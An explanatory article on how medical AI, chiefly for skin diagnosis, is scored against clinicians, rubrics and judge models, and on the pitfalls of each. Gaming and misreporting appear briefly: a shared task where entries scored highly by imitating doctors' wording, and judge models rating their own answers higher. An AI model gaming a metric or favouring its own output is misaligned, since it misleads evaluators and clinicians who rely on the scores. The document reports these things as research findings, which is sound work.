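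Conformal prediction turns a system's probabilities into a list of diagnoses that contains the reference answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Researchers first run the system on calibration cases with known reference answers and note the probability it gave to each reference answer. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, they find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If it is 0.08, the system will list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08 for each new patient. Over many repetitions, at least 90% of the lists will contain the reference answer, provided the new cases are like the calibration cases. Harder cases usually get longer lists.

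The guarantee holds only for the kind of reference used for calibration. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) tested the method on Google's skin cases. They calibrated lists on voted labels to reach 72% coverage, but coverage of the dermatologists' own diagnoses was about ten percentage points lower on average. Voting hides the less common answers, so the calibration cases look easier than they are and the lists come out too short.

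Their remedy is to draw several labels for each calibration case from the dermatologists' combined answers. For the plaque, ten draws might give six labels of psoriasis, three of eczema and one of tinea. This closed the gap in the skin cases. But labels drawn from the same case are not independent, which weakens the mathematical guarantee. If α is the permitted failure rate, *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the guaranteed coverage as 1 − 2α, not the usual 1 − α. For a 72% target, the guarantee is only 44%, although actual coverage can be much higher.

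Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, found that ordinary conformal prediction can withstand errors that scatter labels at random. These errors make the calibration cases look harder than they are, which tends to lengthen the method's lists of possible answers, so the lists are still likely to include the correct one.

A list of diagnoses can cover dermatologists' opinions as promised and still omit the patient's actual disease. For example, a list of psoriasis and eczema would omit the correct diagnosis if the plaque were fungal.

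### What a larger panel cannot fix

If three clinicians each answer 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, their majority answer will be no more accurate than one clinician's.

When most dermatologists would misdiagnose a case, a panel's majority vote is less likely to be right than a single dermatologist. Suppose the plaque is tinea, which one in ten dermatologists would recognise. A single dermatologist has a 10% chance of being right, a majority of three has a 2.8% chance, and a majority of 101 has almost none.

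*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) looked for shared errors in diagnosing skin lesions from dermatoscope images. Dermatologists read one set of images that were difficult for neural networks and a control set that every network had classified correctly. They detected 90% of melanomas in the control set but did poorly on the difficult images. Wrong labels probably don't explain this, since pathology had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 difficult images that came from HAM10000. If the reference had been a panel's reading of the images, many of the shared errors would have counted as correct answers.

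Adding more dermatologists cannot supply missing information either. For the cost of a few extra opinions on the plaque, a clinic could sometimes do a skin scraping instead, if the patient is still available for testing.

Finally, a combined label can omit an important minority view, such as the suspicion of melanoma in the haemangioma case. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026), an article about diagnosing endometriosis, proposes that when three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label should record the spread of their opinions instead of a forced consensus. This works only if the dataset stores each opinion separately, and many published datasets don't.

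Dolphin and Knowles had this problem with SCIN. They needed each of three dermatologists' diagnoses, but the public files did not clearly separate the dermatologists' lists. All three had considered 318 cases good enough to judge, but the researchers could reconstruct valid individual lists for only 78 of them. These 78 cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the other 240, so the information lost in publication also made the test set less typical.

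### More readers or more cases

Each extra opinion on a case that has already been read takes time that a dermatologist could have spent on a new one. Google's three-reader panels produced 11,268 readings of 3,756 cases, and the same number of readings would have covered 11,268 cases with one reading each.

The better choice depends on what the researchers want to know. In the table, they can collect at most 3,000 readings of yes-or-no questions. Each clinician and the weaker of two AI systems are right 85% of the time, the better system is right 95% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. The last column divides the measured gap between the systems by its standard error, so researchers can tell the systems apart more reliably when the number is higher.

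| Readers per case | Cases | Better system's measured score | 95% margin | Measured gap between systems | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 81.5% | ±1.4 points | 7.0 points | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 89.5% | ±1.9 points | 8.8 points | 6.6 |
| 5 | 600 | 92.6% | ±2.1 points | 9.5 points | 5.5 |

Five readers per case are best for estimating the better system's accuracy. They bring its measured score within 2.4 points of the true value, while a single reader leaves it 13.5 points too low, and this improvement outweighs the slightly wider margin of error. One reader per case, with more cases, is best for finding out which system is better. If the clinicians all made the same mistakes, however, the measured score would stay at 81.5% whatever the size of the panel.

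Researchers can vary the number of readers per case. They could collect one reading of each case and several of a random sample, which would show how far dermatologists disagree without tripling the cost. They could also add readers when the first two disagree. In Google's collection, Stutz and colleagues found that high-risk cases had fewer readers on average than low-risk ones, even though the readers suggested a wider range of diagnoses for them.

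The rule for requesting extra readings should not depend on the AI system's answers. If researchers asked for a second opinion only when the system disagreed with the first dermatologist, the extra readings could only raise its score. Some answers marked wrong might be re-marked as correct, but any mistakes the system shared with the first dermatologist would go unchecked.

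## Written answers scored against a clinician's reply, a rubric or a judge model

A patient who asks about a scaly plaque usually wants advice as well as a diagnosis, and dermatologists may disagree about what to advise. If the reference reply recommends a steroid cream and an AI system recommends a skin scraping first, the system will get a low score.

An answer may score low against a dermatologist's reply because the system's advice is bad, which is what the score is meant to measure. But the dermatologist may have left something out, perhaps a scraping they thought sensible but didn't mention because they were writing in a hurry. Both plans may be acceptable, since one doctor might try a cream and look again in two weeks where another would test first. The dermatologist may also be wrong, for example if the plaque is fungal.

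An AI answer can score low because the clinician's reply left something out, gave one of several good plans, or was wrong, and the score doesn't show which. If the reply left something out, researchers can stop penalising answers that go beyond it. If there are several good plans, they can collect more replies. If the reply contains a mistake that most doctors would make, neither change will help, and researchers need other evidence, such as the result of a skin scraping.

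### Overlap in words and meaning

The easiest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. BLEU, a measure first developed for machine translation, counts shared words and short phrases. If the reference answer is "apply a steroid cream twice a day", seven of the eight words in "never apply a steroid cream twice a day" match it, though the advice is the opposite. "Use topical corticosteroids every morning and evening" gives much the same advice but shares no words with the reference.

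BERTScore compares meanings instead. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the measure averages how close each word is to its nearest counterpart in the other text, so "topical corticosteroids" would count as similar to "a steroid cream". But two answers about the same rash can score as similar even when they disagree, because they tend to use related words. A third measure, MEDCON, extracts the medical terms from each text, notes whether the writer affirmed or denied them, and compares the two sets. None of the three can give credit for a good suggestion that the reference doesn't contain.

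Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the MEDIQA-M3G 2024 Shared Task*, used all three measures in a competition to answer patients' questions about skin photographs. For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer the questions in Chinese and then translate its answers into English. Its score on a version of BLEU fell from 7.0 in Chinese to 0.8 in English, while its BERTScore rose from 0.74 to 0.87. Yim and colleagues attributed the fall partly to translation errors and partly to the way BLEU handles Chinese characters, which allows more partial credit. In Chinese, Gemini Pro Vision scored higher than GPT-4 on BLEU but lower on BERTScore.

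### Several reference replies

The competition's cases came from a Chinese website where doctors answer medical questions. In *DermaVQA*, Yim, Fu and colleagues collected 998 cases from the site with 7,214 replies, or about seven per case. In one case, a patient had tried a spray for two months without success. A rural clinic then recommended an ointment for corns, and the skin became redder and worse. One person replied that it was a corn, and another suggested a plantar wart, which is caused by a virus. A third said it was a wart, not a corn, and recommended laser treatment.

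The researchers gave each reply a weight that starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for each of these that applies: the writer has a low standing on the website, the website has not verified them as a doctor, their answer is not the most common one, or their answer is incomplete. The lowest possible weight is 0.6. If the most common answer were "wart", a verified doctor's complete reply of "corn" would lose only 0.1 for being in the minority, so a system could score almost as well with "corn" as with "wart", although they call for different treatment. BERTScore and MEDCON are even more lenient because they use only the best match with any one reply, which is like counting a match with any member of a dermatologist panel.

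A second set, of 490 English-language cases, came from Reddit, where the people replying might not be doctors. The researchers therefore hired dermatologists to write reference replies. Most cases (397) have a reply from only one dermatologist, and the other 93 have two replies.

The competition also showed that a system can score well by imitating doctors' replies. One team took the top three places in English, with BLEU scores of about 12 to 13, while the next team reached 3.8. The winning team's best entry looked for an existing case with a similar photograph and turned a doctor's reply to that case into a standard sentence. That might be a reasonable way to diagnose a rash, but it also produces wording that scores well on BLEU. Yim and colleagues warn that developers could exploit the scoring. Most of the reference replies at least name a diagnosis, so short answers have an advantage.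 An answer that explained why the plaque needed a scraping would score lower.

### Doctors comparing two answers

Doctors can judge whether two differently worded answers give the same advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, took 40 questions that Stanford doctors had sent electronically to specialists in ten fields, not including dermatology. The specialists had answered from the patients' records without examining anyone. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered the same questions, and three internal medicine physicians marked each pair of answers as concordant or discordant.

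By majority vote, the physicians judged that GPT-4.1's advice agreed with the specialist's in 20 pairs and conflicted with it in the other 20. The study can't show who was right when they conflicted, and Wu and colleagues caution against assuming that the specialist's reply was the best care.

Wu and colleagues also asked four language models to compare the answers. The best, DeepSeek R1, agreed with the physicians' majority with a kappa of 0.75, which Wu and colleagues call comparable to the physicians' 0.69 to 0.90. However, each physician's own vote counted towards the majority they were compared with, so they were guaranteed to match it whenever the other two disagreed.

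The physicians' kappas with each other were only 0.34, 0.57 and 0.59, while those of the judge model, DeepSeek R1, with the same three physicians were 0.55, 0.61 and 0.65. On this fairer comparison, the judge model agreed with individual physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better. But the 95% interval for its main result runs from 0.47 to 0.90, and choosing the best of several judges on the same 40 cases probably inflated that result.

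The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. Wu and colleagues told the judge models to mark an answer discordant if it recommended a drug or intervention that the specialist had not. In their example, the specialist wants blood tests before adjusting a thyroid drug, but the AI system recommends raising the dose immediately. In the plaque case, the system, not the specialist, recommends testing first, but a judge model following these instructions would probably still mark its answer discordant.

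Wu and colleagues also split each GPT-4.1 answer into separate claims, about 25 on average, and had a language model check each claim against the specialist's reply. The reply supported 41.0% of the claims, failed to support 10.1%, and did not address the other 48.9%, so those claims could not be marked against it.

This method agreed less well with the physicians' majority (kappa 0.40). The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict, whereas the method weighted every claim equally. For the plaque, a system could match a dozen statements about moisturisers and follow-up but differ on the claim that would decide a physician's verdict.

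Even when the physicians agreed that two answers were compatible, they disagreed about which was better. One preferred the AI answer in 82% of these cases and another in 13%, and their overall agreement was slightly below chance. One physician noted that the specialists had considered a patient's insurance or looked at a heart tracing themselves. Another found the AI answers better organised and easier to read.

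### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces the reference reply with a list of criteria, so an answer can earn marks regardless of its wording. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for about 5,000 invented health conversations. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for 5,620 real consultations from a Chinese internet hospital, all with pictures that patients had uploaded. They cut each consultation off just before the doctor had to give a difficult reply and asked AI models to write that reply.

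Each criterion in their rubrics carries positive points for something the answer should do or negative points for something it should not. The score is:

score = (total points for the criteria that the answer meets) / (total of all the positive points)

Any negative points count in the top line, and a result below zero becomes zero.

A rubric can still reflect one doctor's preferences. The table shows rubrics for the plaque written by two dermatologists, one who would test before treating and one who would start a steroid cream. Both answers mention psoriasis and tell the patient when to return.

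| Criterion | Points from the doctor who tests first | Points from the doctor who treats first |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a skin scraping | +8 | – |
| Recommends a steroid cream without a test | −8 | +8 |
| Mentions psoriasis | +5 | +5 |
| Tells the patient when to return | +3 | +3 |
| **Score for an answer that advises a scraping** | 16/16 = 100% | 8/16 = 50% |
| **Score for an answer that advises a steroid cream** | 0/16 = 0% | 16/16 = 100% |

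The answers rank in opposite orders under the two rubrics. If a study used only one of them, readers would see a precise-looking score and no sign that another dermatologist would have written different criteria. Relying on one rubric therefore has the same problem as relying on one clinician, and adding graders would not solve it because they would all apply the same criteria.

In MedRealMM, a language model drafted each rubric after reading the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then requested changes over three rounds, partly to remove anything too specific to that reply. In a case of tinea on the feet, the draft gave eight points for advising some daily foot care and treatment for two to four weeks after the symptoms disappeared. A physician had the item split in two and changed the duration to two to four weeks in total, plus one or two more after the symptoms cleared.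 Advice to continue treatment for three weeks after the rash had gone would have met the draft's duration requirement but might fail the final one. The change may well be right, but it made one physician's view of how long to treat the standard for scoring answers.

Review by a second doctor offers some protection. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians built 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, and someone other than the case's author reviewed each one. But a reviewer looking for mistakes may approve a defensible preference that they don't share. It would be safer for several doctors to write criteria before seeing each other's. Where they differ, a criterion can accept either plan, for example by giving the points to any answer that recommends either a fungal test or an early check after starting the cream.

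### How doctors' own replies score

Zhou and colleagues scored doctors' and models' replies with the same rubrics. On the full set of cases, the original doctor's reply outscored all 19 models. For 200 cases, other physicians also wrote replies, with ample time and access to reference works. These scored 60.1%, compared with 50.3% for the original doctors' replies and 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five models compared. Newer models have since replaced those five.

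A study that used the routine replies as its reference would have treated as correct many answers that physicians could improve with more time. Because the rubrics started from those routine replies, the scoring should have favoured them, so it is unlikely to explain the ten-point gain from deliberation.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is less reliable. The model drafted and revised the rubrics, which may have raised its scores, although the hospital's limit on reply length, which Zhou and colleagues also built into the scoring, may have lowered them.

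The models' weaknesses depended on the task. On the full set, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the original doctors but also did more of the things that lost points. The gap was clearest when the right response was to ask the patient for more information. The doctors scored about 70% at this stage of a consultation, and every model scored below 50%.

Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the study's cases and had a separate group of physicians mark the replies. On average, a reply met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. An average reply used as the reference would therefore lack about two-thirds of what other physicians thought a good answer should contain.

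AI models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full set of cases, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter marker, scored them. This doesn't mean they gave better advice, because all the criteria count equally and a long answer that covers many minor points can outscore a short one that gets the main decision right. A doctor may also reasonably leave out things that a particular patient doesn't need to know.

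### Judge models compared with doctors

Scoring answers takes physicians a long time, so researchers increasingly use judge models instead. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models reproduce physicians' scores. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models. Eight language models then scored answers from five of its tasks using the original rubrics. The table shows how often two physicians gave similar scores, and how often the best of three leading judge models came close to the physicians' score.

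| What they marked | Two physicians | Best judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Written consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Plans for managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

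"Similar" means within one point on a five-point scale for the first two tasks and within 10% of the full range for the others. The judges fell furthest short on management plans, the task most like advising on the plaque. But that result comes from only three cases, and the gap was smaller on a measure that corrects for chance.

The judge models differed widely in how well they agreed with physicians, and the best one could not have been identified in advance. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the physicians' score 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the published cases, averaging 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the highest on the emergency patients. A researcher who had checked Claude against doctors on the emergency cases would have learned little about how it would score the published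 ones.

Judge models can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, adjusted a judge model's instructions to bring its marks closer to those of six physicians, on a scale from 0 to 3. On cases they had set aside, its average error was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. The error for the final conclusion is larger than if every conclusion had been given a mark of 1.5, which could never be more than 1.5 points out, although the judge's figure may include penalties for unusable output. They also cite a 2026 comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and pooling the judges helped little.

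Several judge models have given lower scores than doctors. In MedRealMM, a physician panel gave one set of Claude Opus 4.7's answers an average of 59.5%, while three judge models gave the same answers 49.3% to 52.7%. The judges also agreed more closely with each other (AC1 of 0.87 to 0.89) than with the physicians (0.81 to 0.83), so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they mark as doctors would. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Doctors may give credit for something that an answer only implies. Scores from judge models and doctors therefore shouldn't be compared as if they were on the same scale.

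### Favouritism, doubt and training

In a study by Philipp and colleagues, in which ten physicians marked short answers to German medical questions, four of the five judge models scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models scored the same answers. The fifth scored its own about four points lower. A model that has learned something false may give a wrong answer and then mark it as correct for the same reason. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent favouritism in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem may be worse in smaller models like most of those Philipp and colleagues tested.

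The judge models also rarely declined to mark an answer. Seven of the nine declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and two of the strongest never did. Physicians, who could decline if they lacked the expertise, typically did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, still agreed with the majority of physicians almost as well as individual physicians did. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which avoids the flaw in the Stanford comparison, and found an average kappa of 0.71. Gemini's kappa with the majority of all ten was 0.69. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, so using that as the benchmark would have made the judge seem better than a physician.

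Training a judge model on doctors' marks can bring its scores closer to theirs. Buckley and colleagues trained a small model, PrecepTron, on between two and 46 cases per task. On diagnostic reasoning, its agreement with the physicians rose from 46% to 61%. In ClinConsensus, training raised a small judge's agreement with both physician groups above the average agreement between the groups. Zheng and colleagues tested this judge on answers from AI models left out of its training data, but apparently on the same cases, so the training data had probably included the same criteria.

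A judge model trained on physicians' marks also learns those physicians' preferences, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge. If those physicians would all have treated the plaque as psoriasis, the model would learn to mark down the answer that recommended a skin scraping.

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to show a weakness in the rubrics. They gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case and had PrecepTron mark its answers. On four of five questions about managing a patient, GPT-5 scored at least 80% after reading about 40 words or fewer of the case. The questions may have given away important details, but the rubrics may also reward sensible advice that would suit almost any similar patient.

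### Dermatologists and an AI judge rank the same plans

*Divergent Realities* (Sengupta and Panda, 2025) compared human and AI judges of dermatology treatment plans. Ten dermatologists in India and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, each wrote plans for five difficult invented cases, such as a man with psoriasis and heart disease who was reluctant to have injections. GPT-4 rewrote all 60 plans in a similar style. The dermatologists then scored each other's plans and the AI plans from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the plans using the same instructions.

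The dermatologists ranked GPT-4o sixth and o3 eleventh out of the 12 authors. Gemini ranked o3 first and GPT-4o second. On average, the dermatologists scored human plans 7.62 and AI plans 7.16, while Gemini scored human plans 6.79 and AI plans 7.75.

Sengupta and Panda suggest that o3 may have recommended newer treatments that the dermatologists found unfamiliar or impractical in India, but that Gemini identified as well supported. That is possible, but AI models might also favour similar kinds of plan or make the same mistakes. The study had no patients and no outside evidence about which plans would work, so it can't show whether the dermatologists or Gemini were right.

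Among the ten human authors, Gemini's ranking was unrelated to the dermatologists' ranking, with a rank correlation of about −0.04. Sengupta and Panda therefore overstate the difference when they describe Gemini's ranking as a complete inversion. The dermatologist whose plans colleagues ranked first came eleventh with Gemini, but both rankings put the same dermatologist last. Gemini marked only five plans per author, so much of its ranking could be due to chance.

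The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The p-value was 0.0313 for both sets of judges, which is what a one-sided test gives when all five of five cases favour the same author. A two-sided test would have given 0.0625. Even so, the two kinds of judge favoured different authors, so companies that relied on different kinds could have reached opposite conclusions about o3.

Differences like this make dermatology studies hard to compare. *Evaluating General-Purpose LLMs for Patient-Facing Use*, a review of 88 studies, found that chance could not explain about 90% of the variation in their results. It attributes this variation to differences in study design and in who or what scored the answers.

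### Whether doctors agree more when marking than when writing

Doctors seem to agree more when they mark a narrow point than when they judge a whole answer. The kappas in the table come from different doctors and different questions, so they are useful mainly for showing this general pattern. Zheng and colleagues report agreement between their two groups of doctors as an F1 score, which averaged 0.77 across 11 AI models. Since both groups marked about half the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54.

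| What the doctors judged | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a short answer was correct, with the right answer on screen | Philipp and colleagues | 0.61 |
| Whether an answer met a criterion | Zheng and colleagues | about 0.54 |
| Whether an answer met a criterion | Hisada and colleagues | 0.51 |
| Whether two sets of advice were compatible | Wu and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Which of two compatible answers was better | Wu and colleagues | −0.12 |

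Physicians can interpret even a yes-or-no criterion differently. In ClinConsensus, the physicians agreed least about answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Many of the disputed answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom would become an emergency, and the physicians had to decide whether that was enough to meet the criterion.

It is harder to say how well doctors agree when they write answers. Pairs of dermatologists gave the same first diagnosis in about 53% of the Stanford skin cases, and the ClinConsensus groups agreed on about 77% of criteria. These figures aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement is much more likely with two options per criterion than with 419 possible diagnoses. Sengupta and Panda came closest to testing agreement on written answers directly, because the same dermatologists wrote plans and marked them. But they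 measured agreement only on the marks, where the intraclass correlation was 0.56.

Dermatologists who would write different replies to a patient can still agree perfectly when they score an answer against a rubric. One might test a plaque with a skin scraping and another might treat it without testing, but both can agree on whether an answer "recommends a skin scraping". Their agreement shows that the criterion is clear. To find out whether it belongs in the rubric, researchers would have to ask both dermatologists what they would have told the patient.

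## When AI is compared with dermatologists

An AI system can outscore dermatologists without being better at diagnosis. Suppose one dermatologist's diagnosis of the scaly plaque is the reference, and an AI system and a second dermatologist are both scored against it. A system that always gives the most common answer, psoriasis, matches the reference 60% of the time. The second dermatologist matches it 46% of the time, because that is how often two dermatologists agree. The system scores 14 percentage points higher, although it has no information that the dermatologists lack.

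### Why the commonest answer wins

The system's lead grows when the reference comes from a panel. If three dermatologists vote and ties are broken at random, the reference is psoriasis 68.4% of the time, eczema 25.2% and tinea 6.4%. The system then matches the reference 68% of the time, while a dermatologist from outside the panel matches it 49% of the time (0.6 × 0.684 + 0.3 × 0.252 + 0.1 × 0.064).

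| Who supplies the reference | System that answers "psoriasis" | Dermatologist compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One other dermatologist | 60% | 46% |
| Three other dermatologists | 68% | 49% |
| A very large panel of others | 100% | 60% |
| Three, including the dermatologist being compared | 68% | 71% |

In the last row, the dermatologist's own vote helps set the reference, which is enough to put the dermatologist ahead. Researchers could therefore report that the same system beats dermatologists or loses to them, depending on whether those dermatologists sat on the reference panel.

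When the reference standard is a single dermatologist's answer, a system that gives the most common diagnosis has an expected score equal to the share of dermatologists who chose it, which is the highest expected score possible. A dermatologist's expected score is the sum of the squared shares for all the diagnoses. The two scores are equal when dermatologists all agree or divide evenly among the diagnoses, so the system scores higher only when they divide unevenly. With two plausible diagnoses, its lead is largest at a 75–25 split, where the system scores 75% and a dermatologist 62.5%.

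The importance of the system's lead depends on how well the majority view matches the actual disease. Suppose 100 patients send photographs that look exactly alike, and 60 of them have psoriasis, 30 have eczema and 10 have tinea, a fungal infection. Dermatologists can't tell the patients apart, so they give the three diagnoses at random in those proportions, and each dermatologist is right for about 46 patients. The system always answers psoriasis, the majority view, and is right for 60. Following the majority is an advantage here because psoriasis is the best available guess for each patient, although the system misses all ten cases of tinea.

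If all 100 patients had tinea, the system would never be right, yet its lead over dermatologists would be exactly the same.

There is good evidence that consistency can improve predictions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites research from 1970 in which a model trained to imitate experts' predictions made better predictions than the experts. Dermatologists could be more consistent, since the six who classified pigmented lesions twice repeated only 59% of their answers. Google's 2020 system, which learned from many dermatologists' votes, may owe part of its small lead over individual dermatologists to greater consistency.

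### When a lead proves greater accuracy

Xu and colleagues also worked out when agreement alone can show that a model is more accurate than the average human reader. Their method compares two limits:

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of readers)

model accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the panel

The first limit holds because two readers who are both right must agree. If each reader is right 80% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they will agree on at least 64% of cases. Agreement of 64% therefore means an average accuracy of at most 80%. A model that matched the panel more than 80% of the time would be more accurate than the average reader. The strict version of the limit also counts each reader's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the test harder to pass with a small panel.

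Google's system would not pass this test. Pairs of its panel members agreed on roughly 60% of cases, so the members' average accuracy could be as high as 77%, but the system matched the panel on 67% of the cases in the reader comparison.

The second limit needs the stronger assumption that, when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The plaque shows how this assumption can fail. Two dermatologists agree 46% of the time, so dermatologists' average accuracy is at most 68%, while the system matches a very large panel every time. The method would therefore rate the system as better than the average dermatologist, even though the system is always wrong if the plaque is fungal.

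### A coin-toss model of expert scores

Divided opinion can also hide a real gap in skill. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by treating each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin, where heads means that the expert gives the majority answer. They set the probability of heads, p, to the share of reference readers who gave that answer. If three out of five radiologists see a fracture, another radiologist has a 60% chance of matching the majority. Over N cases with the same split:

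expected accuracy = p

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

On 100 cases where p is 0.6, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50%, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80%. If p is 0.9, the chance of scoring at least 80% rises to 99%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions averages 50% at either value of p, so the expert's expected lead is 40 percentage points when p is 0.9 and only 10 when p is 0.6.

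Rare diseases lower some scores further. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases that a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive answers that are correct. If m is the share of cases that are positive:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who labels each case correctly with probability p = 0.9 can expect an F1 score of 0.90 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.15 when 1% are. A low F1 score may therefore reflect the mix of cases more than the expert's ability.

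Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the reference, and three other radiologists served as the human comparison. Four AI models from 2025 and 2026 (three versions of Gemini and GPT-5.1) answered the same yes-or-no questions about nine findings, including "support devices" such as tubes and pacemakers. The table compares the three radiologists' average with Gemini 3.

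| Split among the five reference radiologists | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

Gemini 3's F1 score was far below that of the radiologists it was compared with on X-rays where the reference radiologists agreed, and slightly above it where they split 3 to 2. The lead is weak evidence of skill, because it comes from only 50 X-rays and the radiologists were still more accurate. Answering "yes" every time would also have beaten the radiologists' F1 score, with a score of 0.73, because the majority of the reference radiologists had seen a device in about 29 of the 50. The evidence that the gap narrowed is more convincing, because it narrowed in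 both F1 score and accuracy.

For an enlarged heart, the radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Gemini 3 scored 0.66. On the 162 X-rays where the reference was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few answers could have produced much of the difference. Accuracy on the same X-rays differed by seven points.

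Disagreement among the reference radiologists also made the models harder to compare. Gemini 3 did better on cases where the radiologists agreed, but Gemini 2.5 tended to score higher on cases where they split 3 to 2.

### Where the coin-toss model breaks down

The model's predictions were roughly right on average. Across the nine findings, the three comparison radiologists matched 63% of the 3-to-2 majorities, close to the predicted 60%, and 95% of the unanimous answers. On support devices, however, they matched 90% of the 4-to-1 majorities, while the model predicted 80%. A lone dissenter may have misread an X-ray that nearly every radiologist would read the same way. Five opinions give only a rough estimate of what radiologists in general would say.

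A 3-to-2 majority is an especially poor reference standard. If a share p of all radiologists would answer "yes" and five of them happen to split 3 to 2, the probability that the majority says "yes" is also p, the same as for one radiologist chosen at random. Researchers who look only at these cases therefore have the equivalent of a single-clinician reference, despite collecting five readings.

Elangovan and colleagues also assume that the majority answer is correct, so if five dermatologists all called a fungal plaque psoriasis, the case would count among the most certain.

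Another objection is that agreement between people does not limit how well a machine can do. Elangovan and colleagues write that when p is 0.6, expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two people who labelled cases with some randomness, then trained a model on 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the model's F1 score against the two people averaged 0.67, while the two people scored 0.58 against each other. Richie and colleagues also cite a review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that outperformed human agreement.

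Like the system that always answers "psoriasis", the simulated model outperformed the people because it gave the more likely label every time, while they sometimes chose another. It could lose this advantage if it lacked information that the people used. This could happen when a system sees only a photograph but the dermatologists also have the patient's history.

Elangovan and colleagues reply that chance could explain a machine's lead on cases where experts disagree, and that both the machine and the experts still score poorly on them. Chance doesn't explain the simulation's result, since the machine led on average over 100 runs. But their main warning still holds. A system can beat individual experts on disputed cases by being consistent and still do much worse than those experts on clear ones.

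### 652 physicians and three AI systems

Anriot, Yan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2026). They assembled 1,117 cases, each with an ordinary photograph, a dermatoscope image and details about the patient. A group of 652 physicians took a total of 1,092 tests of 100 cases each, choosing among nine diagnostic categories.

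The senior author, Luc Thomas, thought most earlier comparisons had been unfair to people because they did not resemble a real consultation. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Thomas explains that this test included other growths, some very rare, as well as moles and melanomas.

The AI systems were an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a 2025 model trained on more than two million skin images. One version used only dermatoscope images, and the other also used the photographs and patient details. The result for the least experienced physicians comes from Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

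| Reader or system | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians with under 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermatoscope images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

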